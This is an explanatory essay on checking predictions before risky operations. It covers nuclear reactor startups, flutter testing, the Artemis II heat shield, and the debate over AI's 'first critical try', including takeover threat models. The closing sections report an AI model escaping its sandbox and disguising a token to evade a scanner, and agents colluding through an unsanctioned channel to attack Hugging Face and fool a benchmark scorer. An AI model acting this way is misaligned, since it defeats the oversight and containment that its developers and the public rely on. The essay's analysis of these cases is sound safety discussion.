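| Change in k for each 1 °F of warming | 0.00002 |

Boron absorbs neutrons, so the amount in the water at criticality is a sensitive measure of how reactive the fuel is. If the analysts predict 1,500 parts per million and the reactor goes critical at 1,580, the core is more reactive than they calculated. As with the footbridge that sagged too far, they have to find the cause before anyone relies on their other figures.

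These limits suit a familiar type of reactor. A team starting the first reactor of its kind has no earlier cores to draw on, so it has to base its limits on its own estimate of the uncertainty.

After the low-power tests, the operators raise the power in stages. In a new water-cooled plant, they typically hold at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of full power. At each level they map where the core is producing heat and compare the map with the calculated one. This can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong position, which may have little effect on the total power but can make one part of the core too hot. They also deliberately cause some disturbances, such as shutting off the turbine, to see whether the plant responds as predicted.

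A hold point is useful only if the next stage depends on the result. If the schedule allows two days at 50% power but analyzing the data takes a week, the operators will be at 75% before the analysis is finished.

### Widening an aircraft's speed range

Test pilots use the same approach to look for flutter, a vibration in which moving air feeds energy into a wing or tail faster than the structure can absorb it. Flutter can tear an aircraft apart within seconds. Engineers judge how close an aircraft is to flutter by measuring damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away. Damping falls to zero at the speed where flutter begins.

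Before the first flight, engineers shake the aircraft on the ground to measure how it vibrates, and combine the results with a model of the airflow to predict the damping, or how quickly vibrations die away, at each speed. The pilot then flies at a safe speed while a device shakes the wings or the pilot taps the controls. Engineers on the ground measure the damping and compare it with the prediction before they clear the pilot to go faster.

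Here is an invented example:

| Speed | Predicted damping | Measured damping |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 350 knots | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 400 knots | 3.0% | 2.1% |

At 400 knots the aircraft feels normal to the pilot, and the vibrations still die out. The plan calls for 450 knots next, but the engineers should bring the aircraft home instead. The model predicted that the damping would fall by 0.5 percentage points in the last step, and it fell by 1.3. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 480 knots, and the rate is increasing.

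In the 1930s German engineers looked for flutter by plotting the size of the vibration against speed. The vibration grows without limit as the aircraft approaches flutter, much as the neutron count did in Chicago. The method worked on several aircraft, but in 1938 a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered and crashed during one of these tests, probably because the equipment for shaking the aircraft and recording its response was not good enough.

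Extrapolating the measurements is risky even with good equipment, because in some kinds of flutter the damping holds steady and then drops sharply over a small increase in speed. Engineers need the model to predict when this could happen. American rules for new airliners require both flight tests and analysis. The tests have to show adequate damping, with no large and rapid drop, up to the highest speed in the test dives. The analysis has to show that the aircraft would remain free of flutter at speeds about 15% above its design dive speed, which is faster than anyone is expected to fly it.

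### What a stop rule must say

Most teams will stop if something breaks. It is much harder to stop because of an odd reading on a machine that seems to be working, especially when the team is behind schedule and somebody has a plausible explanation. So the team needs to agree on a rule before it sees the result. For one of the steps in Chicago, a written rule might have looked like this (the numbers are invented):

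*Pull the rod out to 13 feet. The trace should level off at 40 within five minutes. If it goes above 44, settles below 36 or is still climbing after ten minutes, put the rod back in. Nobody pulls it out again until the team has found the cause and written down a new prediction.*

The rule gives a quantity, its predicted value and how large a difference between the prediction and the measurement counts. That threshold should come from the combined uncertainty of the two. A real fault can pass unnoticed if the threshold is too large, but if it is too small, the team will have false alarms, and people who have had many of those start to ignore alarms.

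The limits apply both above and below the predicted reading. A trace that settled at 30 would mean that the team was wrong about the pile, the rod or the counter. The pile might be further from critical than the team thought, but the counter might also be reading low, which would be dangerous when the next step goes further. The counter also has to be able to read well past the upper limit, because one that jams at 42 can't show that the trace has reached 44.

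The rule also specifies what to do and what has to happen before anyone resumes, and the conditions for resuming are the easiest part to weaken. A team under pressure may decide that the limit of 44 was too strict and raise it to 50. That is reasonable only if the engineers have found a mistake in their calculation and would have corrected it even if the reading had been well within the limit. Otherwise they are fitting the limit to the result.

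Finally, operators have to be able to stop the system faster than a problem grows. The safety rods in Chicago took about two seconds to fall, and the power took about a minute to double, so the power could hardly change before the rods were in. In a pile at k = 1.009, the power could have grown about a hundredfold in the same two seconds. If stopping is slow, the steps have to be small enough that even a badly wrong prediction leaves time to act. Some operations can't be stopped partway, such as a spacecraft's re-entry on its return from the Moon, which can't be paused while engineers examine the heat shield.

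### The American pilot reactors of 2026

Five reactors in the US Department of Energy's pilot programme had gone critical by early August 2026. In June, Patel (2026) reported in *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* that the second, Valar Atomics' Ward 250, had also completed its zero-power tests. The fourth, Aalo Atomics' test reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, met the programme's 4 July target date (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). The fifth, Oklo's Groves reactor in Lockhart, Texas, was the first of them on private land, according to Patel (2026) in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*.

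Going critical shows that a core contains enough fuel in a suitable arrangement, but reveals little about how well the designers predicted its behaviour. For example, Chicago Pile-1 went critical 18 layers before its planned full height. To judge the predictions, an outsider would need both the calculated and measured values for how much fuel the core needed, where the rods were at criticality, how strongly each rod affected k, and how k changed with temperature.

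"Zero power" means so little power that the fuel hardly warms up. This makes it a good time to discover a mistake, but it leaves most of the safety case untested. The operators don't yet know whether the coolant removes heat as fast as they calculated, or whether the core expands and bends as it heats. They can measure how k responds to temperature by warming the whole core with outside heaters, but at full power the fuel is much hotter than the coolant, so k may respond differently.

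A brief run at zero power produces little of the radioactive waste that keeps heating the fuel after shutdown. In a large reactor that has run for months, this decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power just after the chain reaction stops. A reactor that has only ever produced a few watts has almost none, so shutting it down safely doesn't test its emergency cooling.

Some effects do not appear until a reactor runs at substantial power. In September 1944 operators at Hanford, in Washington state, started the B Reactor, the first large reactor to follow from the Chicago experiment. They raised it to about 9 megawatts. After a few hours the power began to fall, although nobody had moved the rods to lower it, and within a day the reactor had shut itself down. Some hours later it could run again.

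The physicists traced the trouble to xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel after fission and absorbs neutrons very strongly. It decays with a half-life of about nine hours, which explained why the reactor recovered. Chicago Pile-1 had never produced enough of it for anyone to notice. DuPont's engineers had built the new reactor with 2,004 channels for fuel, although the physicists' design needed only about 1,500. The operators filled the extra channels, which added enough uranium to overcome the xenon and bring the reactor to full power.

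## Judging a disputed prediction: the Artemis II heat shield

Nobody can pause a spacecraft's re-entry to check a prediction, so the prediction must be judged before the flight. In April 2026 NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II with a heat shield that had a known flaw. NASA's engineers had predicted that a different path through the atmosphere would keep the flaw from endangering the crew. Two former astronauts with expertise in materials, Charles Camarda and Danny Olivas, examined the evidence. Both concluded that nobody could calculate how the shield would break, but they disagreed about whether to fly.

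### How the first shield broke

The shield covers the blunt end of the Orion capsule and is 16.5 feet across. It is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a mixture of resin, silica fibres and tiny hollow spheres that is meant to burn away slowly. *How NASA engineered around a known Avcoat failure mode* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) explains that the surface turns into a crust of carbon called char, while the resin underneath breaks down into gas. The gas seeps out through the char and pushes the hottest air away from the capsule.

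Orion first returned from the Moon in December 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I flight. Engineers expected the heat shield's charred material to wear away gradually, but it cracked and broke off in pieces at more than 100 places. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) notes that the debris could have made a parachute fail. It also reports that gaps opened at three of the four bolts that had held the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft, and that the bolts melted more than predicted. Investigators found an error in the model of how the bolts heat up, and the corrected model predicted more melting than the capsule's design allowed.

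NASA traced the char loss to the capsule's skip entry, in which a capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again, and then makes its final descent. According to NASA, the heating eased between the dip and the final descent, but the Avcoat stayed hot enough to keep producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable, so the gas could not escape, and the pressure cracked the char.

Before the Artemis I flight, engineers tested Avcoat for a skip entry in arc jets, which blast a sample with electrically heated gas. They used much higher heating rates than the capsule later experienced. Strong heating forms a porous char that lets gas produced inside the Avcoat escape. The gentler heating in flight still produced gas but formed this char more slowly. The higher heating rates therefore kept the failure from appearing in the tests, even though testing above the expected heat looks cautious. After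 the flight, engineers used its measurements to reproduce the actual heating in an improved arc jet, and the Avcoat cracked.

### Keeping the shield and changing the path

Technicians had already fitted the Artemis II capsule with its shield, which was even less permeable than the first. Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*, reported that about 6% of the Artemis I shield's surface was permeable and that the new shield had no permeable areas. NASA had made this change to make the bond between the shield and the capsule easier to test, before it knew that permeability mattered. Replacing the shield would have taken about two years and required a new manufacturing process, which NASA said had uncertainties of its own.

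NASA instead changed the re-entry path to a "lofted entry", in which the capsule comes in more steeply and rises less after the first dip. The shield gets hotter, but for less time. According to *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026), the plan was to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13.

With a skip, Orion can fly as far as 4,800 nautical miles after it enters the atmosphere. NASA wanted this range so that the capsule could leave the Moon at any time and still land near San Diego. The new path shortens the flight and gives up some of that freedom. The inspector general had also warned in 2024 that a new path could make the char loss worse or introduce new kinds of failure.

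### The case for flying

NASA's strongest evidence concerned the cause. None of the permeable areas on the Artemis I shield cracked or lost char. NASA later counted 103 places where char had broken off. If those places had been scattered at random, the chance that all of them would miss the permeable 6% of the surface would be

0.94¹⁰³ ≈ 0.002

The permeable areas might have survived for some other reason, such as being in a cooler part of the shield. But engineers also used the arc jet to test a block with one permeable section and one impermeable section, and the result supported their explanation. In all, they ran 121 tests after the flight and examined about 200 samples from the shield.

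The evidence about the new path was less direct. A NASA team used the Crack Indication Tool, a program that estimates when conditions inside the Avcoat will start a crack. Its results agreed with laboratory tests and with the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I shield. That agreement was closer to calibration than to a blind prediction, because the engineers had fitted the tool to test data and already knew what had happened to the shield.

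Jud Ready, a materials expert at Georgia Tech, defended the ground tests in Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*. He said they had used representative pressures, temperatures and rates of temperature change. The tests before Artemis I were flawed because their heating rates were unrepresentative.

The tool could not calculate how far a crack would spread, so the engineers assumed a bad outcome. Olivas described their method to Chang in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. Whenever the inside of a block reached a certain temperature in the simulation, the block cracked and lost a layer across its entire area. The cavity then heated up faster and could lose another layer. The engineers simulated many variations of the re-entry this way, and enough of the shield survived.

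They also analysed what would happen if a whole block of Avcoat fell off, and found that the carbon fibre and titanium structure underneath would keep the cabin intact for the rest of the re-entry. Artemis I provided some direct evidence of a margin, since its cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit despite the damage to its heat shield.

In 2024 an independent team spent three months reviewing the investigation and agreed with NASA about the cause. Paul Hill, who had been the lead flight director when the Space Shuttle returned to service after the Columbia accident, chaired the team. Hill told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to tell the engineers their plan would never work, but they had a better case than he had thought.

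### Camarda's objections

Camarda was a NASA research scientist for two decades before he became an astronaut, and he flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. In January 2026 he attended a meeting where NASA presented its case for Artemis II. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) explains why that case did not convince him.

His main objection was that the Crack Indication Tool predicts the wrong event. The danger comes when a crack grows and a large piece breaks off, and the tool does not model crack growth. A retired NASA researcher had built a more complete simulation that combined several kinds of physics, but said it could not predict when pieces would break off either.

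Camarda also doubted that the tool could reliably predict where cracks begin. Engineers had fitted it to flat samples 4 to 6 inches across. The real shield is curved and far larger, and it must also withstand vibration and air pressure. The tool leaves out the moisture that Avcoat absorbs on the launch pad, which can crack the material at only about 400 °F. The pressure of the trapped gas depends on permeability, which Camarda said varies by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block.

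NASA described its analysis as conservative and ran it with many different inputs. Camarda replied that varying the inputs cannot make up for missing physics. A crack changes how easily gas escapes, which changes the pressure, which affects how the crack grows. NASA had faced a similar problem before Orion's first test flight in 2014, when an earlier type of Avcoat shield cracked during manufacture. *Estimating Orion Heat Shield Failure Due To Ablator Cracking* describes how engineers estimated the chance of a crack during that flight and the chance that the structure underneath would then overheat. To estimate the chance of overheating after a crack on Artemis II, engineers would have needed to know how much Avcoat a crack could remove, or at least the maximum.

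Two of Camarda's objections came from NASA's own data. A chart of when pieces broke off the Artemis I shield showed that about 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces came off in the first four minutes, during the first dip. Gas that built up between the dips could not have caused those losses, so Camarda concluded that the new path would do little to prevent them. He also found a picture of Avcoat that had cracked and shed material in an arc jet in 2019. If he read the picture correctly, the programme had dismissed at least one warning from its tests before Artemis I.

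Camarda also objected that NASA had not tried the new path on an uncrewed flight, and that the Artemis II shield was more likely to shed material than the Artemis I shield because it was less permeable. He distrusted the independent review, writing that the reviewers had no money for their own tests, that their leader had ruled out dissenting opinions, and that NASA had redacted almost the whole report. He compared the Crack Indication Tool with Crater, the equation that engineers had used far outside its tested range before Columbia was lost.

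Camarda still expected the crew to return safely and put the chance at 95%, a figure he called a hunch. Ed Pope, another heat shield expert, put the chance of a failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Pope's estimate also seems to have been a personal judgment. Camarda wanted NASA to delay the flight and develop a model that included all the relevant physics.

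### Why Olivas accepted the risk

Olivas had served on the independent review team. He told Chang that Camarda was "100 per cent correct" about the lack of a physics-based model, and that the way Avcoat behaves makes such a model almost impossible. He called the shield "deviant" and expected it to crack.

Olivas accepted the risk because NASA's engineers needed to show only that enough Avcoat would remain, or that the structure underneath would hold if it didn't. Their case did not require a detailed prediction of the cracks. He had doubts until the engineers' presentation at the January meeting resolved them. His account of the review also differs from Camarda's. He told Krishna (2026, *Artemis II's last test*) that he could go anywhere and see anything he wanted, and that he had independent tests done.

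NASA's case therefore depended on its assumptions being truly pessimistic. The simulation removed a block one layer at a time, starting at a certain temperature. If moisture had already opened deep cracks, a thicker piece might come off, and it might do so sooner. The analysis of a missing block covers part of that danger, but a reviewer would want to know what happens if two neighbouring blocks fail and how long the structure can survive without them. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, told Wattles that tests had shown the structure could survive the heat briefly. He did not fear for the crew, but he considered the risk moderate rather than low.

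### Nine places instead of 103

Artemis II landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. The day before, Krishna had reported that Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, expected the heat shield might lose some char, but less than on Artemis I.

NASA (2026) published its detailed analysis on 15 October and concluded that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports that char broke off at nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and that NASA estimated a tenfold reduction in both cracking and char loss. NASA attributed the improvement to the shorter flight through the atmosphere. Marín reports that the erosion around the bolts did not recur. Engineers were still testing samples and comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much of the shield had worn away.

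### What one safe return can show

The crew's survival is weak evidence about the risk they took. Suppose a reviewer had thought before the flight that Camarda's estimate of a 1 in 20 chance of disaster was as likely to be right as an estimate of 1 in 1,000. The first estimate gives a 95% chance of a safe return and the second gives 99.9%. After the landing, the probability that the lower estimate is right would be

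0.999 / (0.999 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The reviewer started at 0.50, so the safe return hardly helps to choose between the two.

The count of damaged places is much more informative, because the two sides expected different results. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first dip, and the 103 places followed the same timing as the larger pieces, more than 40 would have remained, but there were nine. According to NASA's explanation, the less permeable shield should have made the damage worse, so the shield itself is unlikely to account for the improvement. Camarda was apparently wrong that changing the path would do little.

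Why the new path worked so well is less clear. It changed the first dip as well as what came after, so the result doesn't prove that gas trapped between the dips was the main cause. The timing of the nine losses might help settle this. According to NASA (2026), aircraft filmed the capsule during re-entry, and the images should show when the char came off.

The flight also only loosely tested how accurately NASA could predict the damage. Hu's forecast of less char loss would have been right whether there were nine damaged places or fifty. By contrast, NASA predicted the capsule's speed as it reached the atmosphere, nearly 24,000 miles per hour, to within one mile per hour. The speed depends on the laws of motion, which are very reliable, while the damage depends on a material that nobody can model well. A stricter test would have compared the number of damaged places with a range the engineers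 had published before the flight.

Artemis II provided little evidence about the safety margin because its heat shield lost so little material. Artemis I is better evidence, since its shield lost far more and still protected the cabin. But that evidence covers only the pieces that happened to break off. Camarda argued that the size, position and timing of the losses could have been worse, and that nobody could claim a margin without understanding how the shield failed.

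A good result doesn't prove that NASA made a good decision, since it had to decide without knowing the result. Before the launch, Camarda worried that a safe flight would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound. Olivas shared the concern, and told Wattles that people who get lucky sometimes convince themselves they're better than they really are. Shuttle managers had made this mistake before both fatal accidents, when they took comfort from earlier flights that had survived similar problems.

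The decision was defensible on the evidence available before the launch. Engineers had reproduced the failure on the ground, the new path addressed its likely cause, and the structure under the shield offered some protection if the crack predictions were wrong. But an uncrewed flight could have revealed the same nine damaged places without risking four lives. Because the review was almost entirely redacted, outsiders had little basis for judging whether the risk was closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

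NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat on Artemis III. This should help trapped gas escape, but the changed material needs its own tests, and the count from Artemis II can't replace them. A better understanding of the physics may eventually help too. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes how NASA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory watched heat shield material as it broke down. Researchers had usually seen the material only before and after heating.

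### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge a prediction like this one, for any kind of system, could ask:

1. Does the model predict the event that would cause the harm, or only an earlier event that might lead to it?
2. Which results did the engineers already know when they built the model, and what has it predicted that they didn't know?
3. Do the tests match real conditions in every way that matters? Could a harsher test prevent the failure it is supposed to reveal?
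4. Which observations fit the explanation badly? The reviewer should ask to see the tests that the team set aside as well as the ones in its presentation.
5. What else does the proposed fix affect? The inspector general, for example, told NASA to analyse Orion's bolts again with models that included the char loss and any change to the flight.
6. If the model is wrong, what limits the harm, and does that limit depend on the same assumptions as the model?
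7. What numbers did the engineers write down beforehand, and what result would make them cancel the next flight even if everyone came home safely?
8. Could a test with nobody at risk answer the question, and what would the delay cost?
9. Have the people who disagree seen the data, and can they run tests of their own?

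## The argument that advanced AI needs prediction before operation

NASA could have flown Orion's new re-entry path with nobody aboard. Some AI researchers argue that the developers of a sufficiently capable AI system will have no such option, because the first realistic test would put everyone at risk. Their argument has three premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do harm that nobody can undo, such as taking power away from people for good.
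2. The conditions in which it could do so differ from those of any safe test, since a test is safe only if the system can't do that kind of harm during it.
3. Good behaviour under one set of conditions is evidence about another only to the extent that somebody understands how the two are related.

If all three hold, developers need to understand the system well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they have never tested. The first critical try is the first time the system operates in those conditions.

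### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build an AI capable of killing everyone with anything like today's understanding. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they distinguish between Before, when the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers have to work on alignment, which means making an AI's aims match what people intend, during Before, and the result has to hold during After.

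They compare this with making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could watch him and throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could instead trick a weak AI into believing it can seize power, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI fooled this way is less capable than one that could actually seize power. Developers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict how they would change if the opportunity were real. But that prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work. Nobody could have tested the theory on a mind that powerful, so it would be an embedded model used outside its tested range.

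Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long series of essays on alignment, accepts most of this. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He also points out that people sometimes solve it. He is quite confident that his own best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. That confidence draws on a great deal of experience with other human beings, and people have much less experience with AI systems. Carlsmith lists five things that make the AI case harder:

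- Developers may be unable to tell whether the AI is behaving well, even in a safe test.
- They may be able to tell, but not know how to make it behave better.
- They can't test some situations often enough, or at all, such as tasks that take months.
- The AI may actively undermine the tests.
- Nobody can yet read its internal reasoning well.

### What Fermi's pile can support

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the first nuclear reactor to show what success on a dangerous first try requires. The pile had almost none of the visible safety measures that people now expect. They credit the safe outcome to Fermi, who "had predicted the rules in advance". He knew how little he could raise the neutron multiplication factor, k, above 1 before the reaction grew too fast to control, and he stopped well short of that point.

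They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had raised k as the power grew, the pile might have run away before anyone could respond, leaving an exclusion zone around Chicago. They don't conclude that he was wrong to go ahead, since the experiment could not have destroyed the human species and the country was at war. Their example of such a surprise is Castle Bravo. They give the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick reject, but the yield did far exceed the forecast.

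The history of the pile also gives some support to the other side, because much of the understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares admire came from small, safe experiments. Fermi's team knew about delayed neutrons from tests on a small sample of uranium. It got the critical size wrong, but found the error safely as the pile grew.

Those experiments were informative because the physicists had equations for predicting the behavior of a large pile from measurements of a small one. AI developers have no equivalent equations for determining how close a system is to being able to take over, or whether it would try.

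### A sensor for the Sun and an AI that founds companies

Steven Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could test for heat and radiation on the ground but could not rehearse the flight, and the component still worked the first time.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes explains that this was possible because the firm's engineers knew exactly what such a device had to do, such as report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds with noise within a stated limit. They also knew the conditions it would meet. Their models extended from the tolerances of single parts to the performance of the whole device, and the results of a wide range of tests had matched those models.

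Byrnes then imagines applying this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Its owner might want it to found and run a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. The owner wants the AI because it will do things that nobody could have written down, so the engineers can't complete even the first step.

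Byrnes still thinks the method is necessary, because getting such a system right the first time would be very difficult even with it and hopeless without it. He suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and says he doesn't know how anyone would write or test such a specification.

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering fields and write long, detailed specifications. Byrnes objected that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that if it reliably obeyed the spirit of the list, one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough.

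One reader suggested a more modest goal, such as making a single response from an AI model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain. He is right that the figure would not carry over to new conditions, but it could still be useful in a system with backups. British nuclear analysts, for example, assume only modest reliability from software and rely on separate backups for the rest. However, backups help only if they fail independently, and it is doubtful that copies of one AI model would.

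### Calculating a Compton constant

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark called for AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced system, and to do so before anyone builds it. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million.

Nobody has a calculation for the aims of an AI system like the one that ruled out atmospheric ignition. Suppose a company nevertheless arrives at one in a million, but its reasoning has a 10% chance of being seriously flawed, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then

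0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the two guesses. The exercise might still be useful, because a company that publishes a figure also has to publish the assumptions behind it, and other people can attack them. But Compton's own figure may have had no calculation behind it at all, and a Compton constant could easily turn out the same way.

### The case for learning from use

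OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment. Real use reveals risks that no theorist predicted, and society gets time to adapt.

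OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that a future model may be too risky to release despite its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only what the model invents.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post tips the company towards releasing a model unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025). Predicted operation instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to operate the system. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, argues that OpenAI's plan relies on unproven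 assumptions and that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs a special method. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, and they reject treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a summary of their later work, reports their view that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Companies, governments and users would then have many chances to intervene. This view resembles Wildavsky's case for trial and error and has the same weakness, since it works only while errors stay small and separate.

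Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes the danger much more seriously. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception in weak systems. Developers also train AI continuously as it gets more capable, so they don't have to move it from low to high intelligence in one jump. Before any AI can overpower everyone, slightly weaker ones should be speeding up safety research.

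Christiano worries most about institutions. In most fields, makers have to fix a product that doesn't work. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to face the problem until it is too late.

Carlsmith's view falls between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Researchers can test an AI on a huge range of safe inputs at computer speed, which no psychologist can do with people, and the AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will meet. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a partial review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he adds that the AI need not share human values exactly. It has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and it might do this reliably even with strange motives, just as an image classifier can sort pictures well without seeing them as people do. He still calls relying on this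 extremely dangerous. Success on the first try would be real evidence, but each more capable generation of AI would again have to go from safe tests to dangerous situations.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether people should want to prevent small failures. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* they describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend who wants to limit her injuries should refuse.

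Applied to AI, this argument has four premises. A serious failure is certain. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure until the AI is more powerful. Nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. If all four are true, people should not make AI safer.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that an early failure does one unit of harm and a late one does a hundred. If the early failure would lead people to stop, a measure that prevents it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 99% chance of preventing the late one too. Cappelen and colleagues think that safety measures can't be that reliable, because they always depend on fallible people and machines, and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than damage.

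But if people keep building after the early failure, they suffer its harm and may suffer the later failure too. So the value of a small failure depends on whether people change their plans because of it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, but their reply doesn't account for a climber who breaks an ankle and learns to stay on the ground.

The argument is strongest against fixes that remove a symptom and let development continue. It has little force against a stop rule, which requires engineers to halt work when they find an unexplained reading.

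### The Hugging Face break-in

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer it ran on, so that it could post a result on a public website. In another case, it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

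On the same day, OpenAI's investigators connected its own AI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed with one another.

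OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

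Most of those who attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to generate any flag, so they weren't looking for the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

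### Is there a sharp threshold?

The argument for prediction applies even if AI improves gradually. Byrnes compares gradual development to testing smaller bombs first when the fear is that a full-sized one might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

His analogy is a good argument against relying on tests that only pass or fail. Physicists learn little from a small bomb that doesn't ignite the air, but a measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse would help them assess the danger of a bomb of any size. Gradual progress is useful if developers measure something they can connect to the danger, but much less useful if they only observe that nothing terrible has happened yet.

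Christiano finds hard thresholds implausible, though he also expects little time between weak AI and very strong AI. He may have become less confident that the transition will be gradual. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow transition, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This report is second-hand, and it concerns the speed of change, not whether early systems resemble later ones.

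The Hugging Face incident fits a gradual build-up better than a sudden jump. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible, it found that attempts to probe the system's limits and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common as training went on. Christiano can fairly say that there was a trend to learn from, but the consequences grew much faster than the trend. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it, and together they did things that none could have done alone. Nobody at OpenAI had forecast this from the trend.

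### Do small failures resemble large ones?

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith notes that people who get something complex right the first time have usually practised in conditions similar enough to the real ones. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on what small failures have in common with a large one.

The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the break-in did. Scott Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), compares this with learning that you have cancer and being reassured because the first symptom is a mild cough. The first case of a danger shows that the danger is real, but it is weak evidence of how bad later cases will be if the cause is growing.

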